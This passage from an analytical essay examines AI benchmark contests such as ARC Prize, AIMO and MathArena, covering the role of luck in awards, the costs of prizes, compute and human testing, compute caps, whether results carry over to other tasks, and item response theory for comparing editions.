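A contest can award its prizes fairly without measuring ability precisely. NVIDIA deserved first prize in the second AIMO contest if every entrant faced the same problems and hardware and the rules said that the highest private score would win. A repeat with new problems might have produced a different winner, but entrants accept that risk when they enter.

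Organizers can still reduce the influence of luck on large awards. The top award in the first AIMO contest required at least 47 of 50 correct answers on both leaderboards. A program that solves 90% of such problems in the long run would reach 47 on one set about 25% of the time, but on both only about 6% of the time. The second set also makes the award harder to win for a program that deserves it. A program whose long-run rate is exactly the 94% target would reach 47 on both sets only about 42% of the time.

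An organizer could measure how good the winning program is by holding back some problems and running the program on them several times after awarding the prizes. The new score would not depend on the luck that helped the program win.

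## What the competitions cost and how narrow their tasks are

Longer tests and repeated runs make results more precise but contests more expensive. Prize money is the most visible cost. According to *ARC-AGI-2*, prizes for the ARC contests grew from $20,000 in 2020 to $100,000 in 2022 and 2023, and to $1.1 million in 2024. Organizers don't always pay out the full amount, because much of it can depend on a target that nobody reaches. In 2025, ARC Prize gave $50,000 to the five best teams, $75,000 to the three best papers, and a few smaller awards, but nobody won the Grand Prize.

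The organizers of Humanity's Last Exam, a private test covering dozens of subjects, offered $500,000 in prize money for difficult questions, according to *MathArena*.

Computing can cost about as much as the prizes. The winning ARC entry of 2025 used about $0.20 of computing per task, or $48 for all 240 hidden tasks. If each of that year's 15,154 entries had used as much, the total would have been about $727,000. The real figure was probably lower, since some entries must have crashed or finished early. Testing a commercial model on ARC-AGI-3 costs tens of thousands of dollars. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions on a level as the human baseline. This cutoff hardly affects the scores, because a model that finished the level later would have earned less than 4% for it.

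When experts mark the answers, their time is probably the largest expense. In First Proof's June round, refereeing each proof took about a day and a half of expert time. At an assumed rate of $500 a day, that comes to about $770 per proof, more than 60 times the cost of generating one with ChatGPT.

### The cost of one hidden task

ARC Prize published enough detail about ARC-AGI-2 to estimate what it paid people to try out the tasks. It recruited 407 people for 515 sessions of 90 minutes each. Testers received $115 to $150 per session and $5 for each task they solved. They solved 8,277 test grids, or roughly 6,100 tasks at an average of about 1.35 test grids per task.

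| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Session fees | 515 × $115 to $150 | $59,000 to $77,000 |
| Bonuses | 6,100 × $5 | $31,000 |
| Total | | $90,000 to $108,000 |
| Per hidden task | total ÷ 240 | $375 to $450 |

The estimate leaves out the testing room, the software, and the wages of the people who designed and reviewed the tasks. Paying a designer $50 an hour for a day's work on each hidden task would roughly double it. But the same sessions also covered the 120 public evaluation tasks, and spreading the original estimate over all 360 tasks gives $250 to $300 each.

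Much of the money went on tasks that ARC Prize did not use for evaluation. It tested 1,848 grids, or nearly 1,400 tasks. ARC Prize also used the results to sort the chosen tasks into public, semi-private and private sets of almost equal difficulty, with average human accuracy within one percentage point. If the sets were not so closely matched, a gap between an AI system's public and private scores would be harder to interpret.

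Testing people is much cheaper when the tasks are not secret. For *H-ARC* (2024), researchers paid 1,732 online workers $10 each, with a possible $1 bonus, to try tasks from the 800 public ones in ARC-AGI-1. That is about $22 per task before bonuses and fees, and at least ten people attempted a typical task. ARC Prize could hardly have done the same with hidden tasks, because any worker could have copied one and posted it, so it tested people in a conference room, at most 34 at a time.

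Games are more expensive to produce than puzzles. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on 486 people and kept 135 of the games, of which 110 are hidden. If each person attended only one session, the session fees alone were about $510 to $620 per hidden game. The studio probably spent far more on wages, since its developers also built their own game engine after finding a commercial one too slow.

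### What compute caps reward

A compute cap controls these costs and lets people without a data centre compete. It also makes scores easier to compare, because every entry has the same resources during the test, and it limits how far a team can get by trying huge numbers of possibilities. In the 2020 ARC contest, the winner solved about 20% of the private tasks, but the entries between them solved 49%, mostly by brute-force search. With much more computing power, a team might have combined those searches and scored far higher without a better method.

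However, a cap also rewards skill at fitting a large model onto a small machine. Frieder used a model with 176 billion parameters in the 2026 ARC contests. At the common precision of 16 bits per parameter, it would need about 352 gigabytes of memory, but the contest machines had only 96. Frieder removed some of the model's specialized parts, stored most of the rest at three bits, and trained the compressed model to imitate the original. Even the full model would need only about 66 gigabytes at three bits per parameter. Such compression helps anyone who wants to run a strong model cheaply, but it has little to do with solving puzzles.

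The cap can also make a capable but slow model look weak. In the third AIMO contest, Nitarach tried Nemotron-Super-120B, which had scored 95.4% on a student contest from February 2025. Nemotron uses 12 billion parameters for each token it generates, compared with about 5 billion for gpt-oss-120b. Nitarach ran it with only three attempts per problem, and it scored 23 out of 50. Having few attempts doesn't fully explain the score, because gpt-oss-120b scored 36 with three. The AIMO problems were also harder than the student contest's. Still, the result is poor evidence of what Nemotron could do with more time.

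Without a cap, companies can spend far more on a single problem. In one example from ARC Prize, Gemini 3 Pro solved an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 on the same puzzle. Capped contests are therefore a good guide to what small systems can do at low cost, but not to the limits of AI.

Capped entries still compete on only partly equal terms, because the cap applies during the test. A team with a large budget can spend as much as it likes on training beforehand.

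### Tasks that a computer can mark

Because expert marking is expensive, most of these contests ask for something a computer can check, such as a whole number, a coloured grid or a winning move. Their results therefore probably overstate how capable AI is at other kinds of work. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that current reasoning models can automate a task if they know enough about the subject and answers can be checked exactly. Exact checking also lets developers train a model by rewarding correct answers, so the tasks that are easiest to mark tend to be the easiest to train for.

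Automatic marking can measure other qualities if the test is carefully designed. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a test that prompts models to prove mathematical claims that recent research has shown to be false. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so an AI judge only has to classify the response, not check the mathematics. A response gets no points for claiming a proof, two for stating that the model cannot find one, and three for stating that the claim is false. A program that always gave up would therefore score 66.7%, and none of the open models beat that. The test measures honesty about failure, which a contest like AIMO does not measure because it has no penalty for wrong guesses.

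Prizes narrow the results further, because they encourage teams to build systems for one task. ARC Prize ran a small preview contest for ARC-AGI-3 in the summer of 2025, with three hidden games. The winner, from Tufa Labs, scored 12.58% with a small neural network that learned which actions would change the screen. Both top entries searched for solutions by trying as many actions as possible. When the full test came out in March 2026, the best commercial models scored below 1%. The games were different, so the scores are not directly comparable, and the small network's higher score does not mean it was the more generally capable system.

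Mathematical ability doesn't guarantee related skills either. Dekoninck and colleagues gave four AI agents 48 hours and $500 each to write a blog post about mathematical reasoning in AI. GPT-6.1 Sol, which led their mathematics ranking, wrote a technically strong post that was too long and specialized for a general audience. They considered only Claude Opus's post very relevant and insightful, and it still needed editing. This was an informal trial with one post per agent, but a contest with numerical answers would not have measured this difference.

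### Do good results carry over?

The best-documented success outside a contest comes from OpenVaccine, the 2020 Kaggle competition on mRNA vaccines, which Sculley and colleagues cite in defence of competitions. These vaccines lose potency as their molecules break down, so the organizers asked teams to predict how quickly each nucleotide (letter) in an RNA molecule would degrade. The contest used molecules of up to 130 letters. In *Deep learning models for predicting RNA degradation via dual crowdsourcing*, Wayment-Steele, Kladwang and colleagues (2022) then tested the top two models on 188 mRNAs of 504 to 1,588 letters.

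The laboratory could measure only how fast each long molecule degraded as a whole, so the researchers added up the models' predictions along the molecule. They compared the results with those of DegScore, an older model, and those of a baseline that applied XGBoost, a stronger standard learning method, to DegScore's inputs.

| Model | Error in the contest (lower is better) | Correlation with measurements on long mRNAs (higher is better) |
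|---|---|---|
| Kazuki2 (runner-up) | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Nullrecurrent (winner) | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| DegScore with XGBoost | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| DegScore | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Both contest models beat DegScore on the long molecules, so their ability carried over. But the winner's error was 22% lower than the XGBoost baseline's in the contest, and that advantage almost disappeared on the long mRNAs. No model's correlation came close to 0.88, the highest the researchers estimated was possible given measurement error. With 188 molecules, a correlation of 0.43 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.54, so the order of the models is also uncertain. OpenVaccine therefore supports Sculley and colleagues, but less strongly than their summary suggests.

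The third AIMO contest was less encouraging, because Nemotron-Cascade-2-30B-A3B, despite its reported IMO gold, did worse than the general-purpose gpt-oss-120b. One pair of models is too little evidence for Nitarach's conclusion that ability on one set of problems does not transfer to another, especially since gpt-oss-120b is about four times as large and the IMO requires proofs.

Rankings seem to carry over between similar mathematics tests. In *MathArena*'s 2025 results, the rank correlations between three student contests were all above 0.8. Dekoninck and colleagues compared 28 models on research questions they took from recent papers and on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a private test written by experts, and found a correlation of 0.95. However, newer models tend to be better at both, and a wide range of ability produces a high correlation even if the tests rank models of similar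 strength differently. The two leading models changed places when the task was to write computer-checked proofs. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 47.2% of those problems, while GPT-6.1 Sol, which led on the other tests, solved 35.8%.

High scores on ARC-AGI-1 did not carry over even to ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles in the same format. OpenAI's o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. The ARChitects' program, which won the 2024 contest, scored 56% on the first and 2.5% on the second.

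Low scores can mislead too. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 puzzled OpenAI, because the model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, and completed a Pokémon game. The harness partly explained the score. But anyone who took the original score as a measure of general ability would have badly underestimated the model's ability in mathematics.

ARC Prize makes a stronger claim for its puzzles, arguing that rising scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 signalled that models had gained the reasoning ability that made AI coding tools widely useful. The timing fits, but many other test scores rose over the same period. A better check would be whether ARC scores predict which of several models released at about the same time is most useful for programming. ARC Prize's paper does not report such a comparison.

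### Short-lived tests

ARC Prize began developing ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021 and released it in March 2025. Its last contest ended in November 2026, so the test took about twice as long to build as it was in use. ARC Prize reported that the best verified score for a commercial model on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% in March 2026 to 62.7% by early September. An organizer who spends years building a test now risks models solving it soon after its release.

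Harder tasks extend a contest's life but make it difficult to compare one year with the next. Statisticians who design school exams have a method for this, called item response theory. It resembles the Elo system for chess, with questions as the opponents. In its simplest form, a model with ability *a* facing a question of difficulty *d* has

chance of success = 1/(1 + e^(*d* − *a*)).

Winners of two editions can have the same score even if the newer system is much better, because the newer questions may be harder. Suppose all the questions in an old edition have a difficulty of 0 and those in a new one a difficulty of 2. The old winner, with an ability of 0, solved 50% of the old questions and would solve about 12% of the new ones. A new winner that solves 50% of the new questions has an ability of 2 and would solve about 88% of the old ones.

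Putting both editions on one scale requires some systems to attempt questions from each and score neither too low nor too high. OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 scored 34.5% and 53% on ARC-AGI-1, but both scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize treats scores below 5% as little more than noise. These results therefore give almost no information about how much harder the new puzzles are for a system between those two levels.

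Human results also help compare scores from different years. If students of a given rank do about equally well in two editions, a model that matches them in one should match them in the other. *MathArena* used this idea to compare the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, a US olympiad qualifying exam. Many models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher on the 2024 exam than expected from the students' results, probably because the older questions were in their training data.

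### MathArena as a cheaper alternative

MathArena, a project based at ETH Zurich, originally avoided most of these costs by using problems that other people had written for student contests. Its researchers ran AI models on the problems within hours or days of their publication. For the 2025 paper, they tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions. Running the models cost about $2,000, or about $12 per problem for all the models together, not counting development. For two of the contests, the students' scores also provided a human comparison at no extra cost.

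As in Game Arena, MathArena's organizers choose which public models to test, so companies cannot opt out. It offers no prizes to attract systems built for the test. But MathArena has less control than a contest with secret problems. Its problems are already public when testing starts, so a company could in theory update a closed model with them first, though the researchers consider a few days too short for this. They also found that 8 of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME had similar versions online before the exam. Most of these were easy, and the effect on the overall results was small. MathArena also could not make the problems harder as models improved. By 2026, it had retired all its student contests because models had nearly solved them or might have trained on them.

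MathArena now takes its questions from new research papers. Each month, an AI model searches for papers with suitable results, turns the results into questions and checks the questions. A person then reviews those that pass. One edition costs about $100 in model use and takes a day of the reviewer's time. The August 2026 edition had 57 questions, so each cost less than $2 before the reviewer's pay. ARC Prize spent hundreds of dollars per hidden task on human testing alone.

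The answers are in published papers, so MathArena has to run the models without internet access. It also retires each edition after three months, because later models may have trained on the papers. Dekoninck and colleagues report that a model almost always does about as well on editions from before its release as on later ones, which suggests contamination is limited so far. Sculley and colleagues would still reject the approach, since their rule treats anything published online as leaked.

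Developers can also easily imitate cheap questions. The researchers used the same method on older papers to produce almost 6,000 practice questions, and a large company could produce far more. Training a small model on answers to these questions raised its score by 2.8 percentage points on the research questions and by 10.6 points on a true-or-false version of BrokenArXiv.

MathArena tries to reproduce a company's reported results before publishing its own, and investigates any discrepancy. This can catch faults such as a server cutting answers short. But if the researchers look harder for faults when a score is lower than the company's figure than when it is higher, the published scores will tend to be too high. This bias is less likely in a contest with fixed rules.

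Running the models is expensive even when the questions are cheap. At an average of $11.49 per question, testing Gemini 4 Argon on all 373 current questions would cost about $4,300. MathArena therefore does not run every model on every question and uses item response theory to estimate the missing results. In July 2026, it skipped its monthly set of research questions because it could not afford to create the questions and test models on them.
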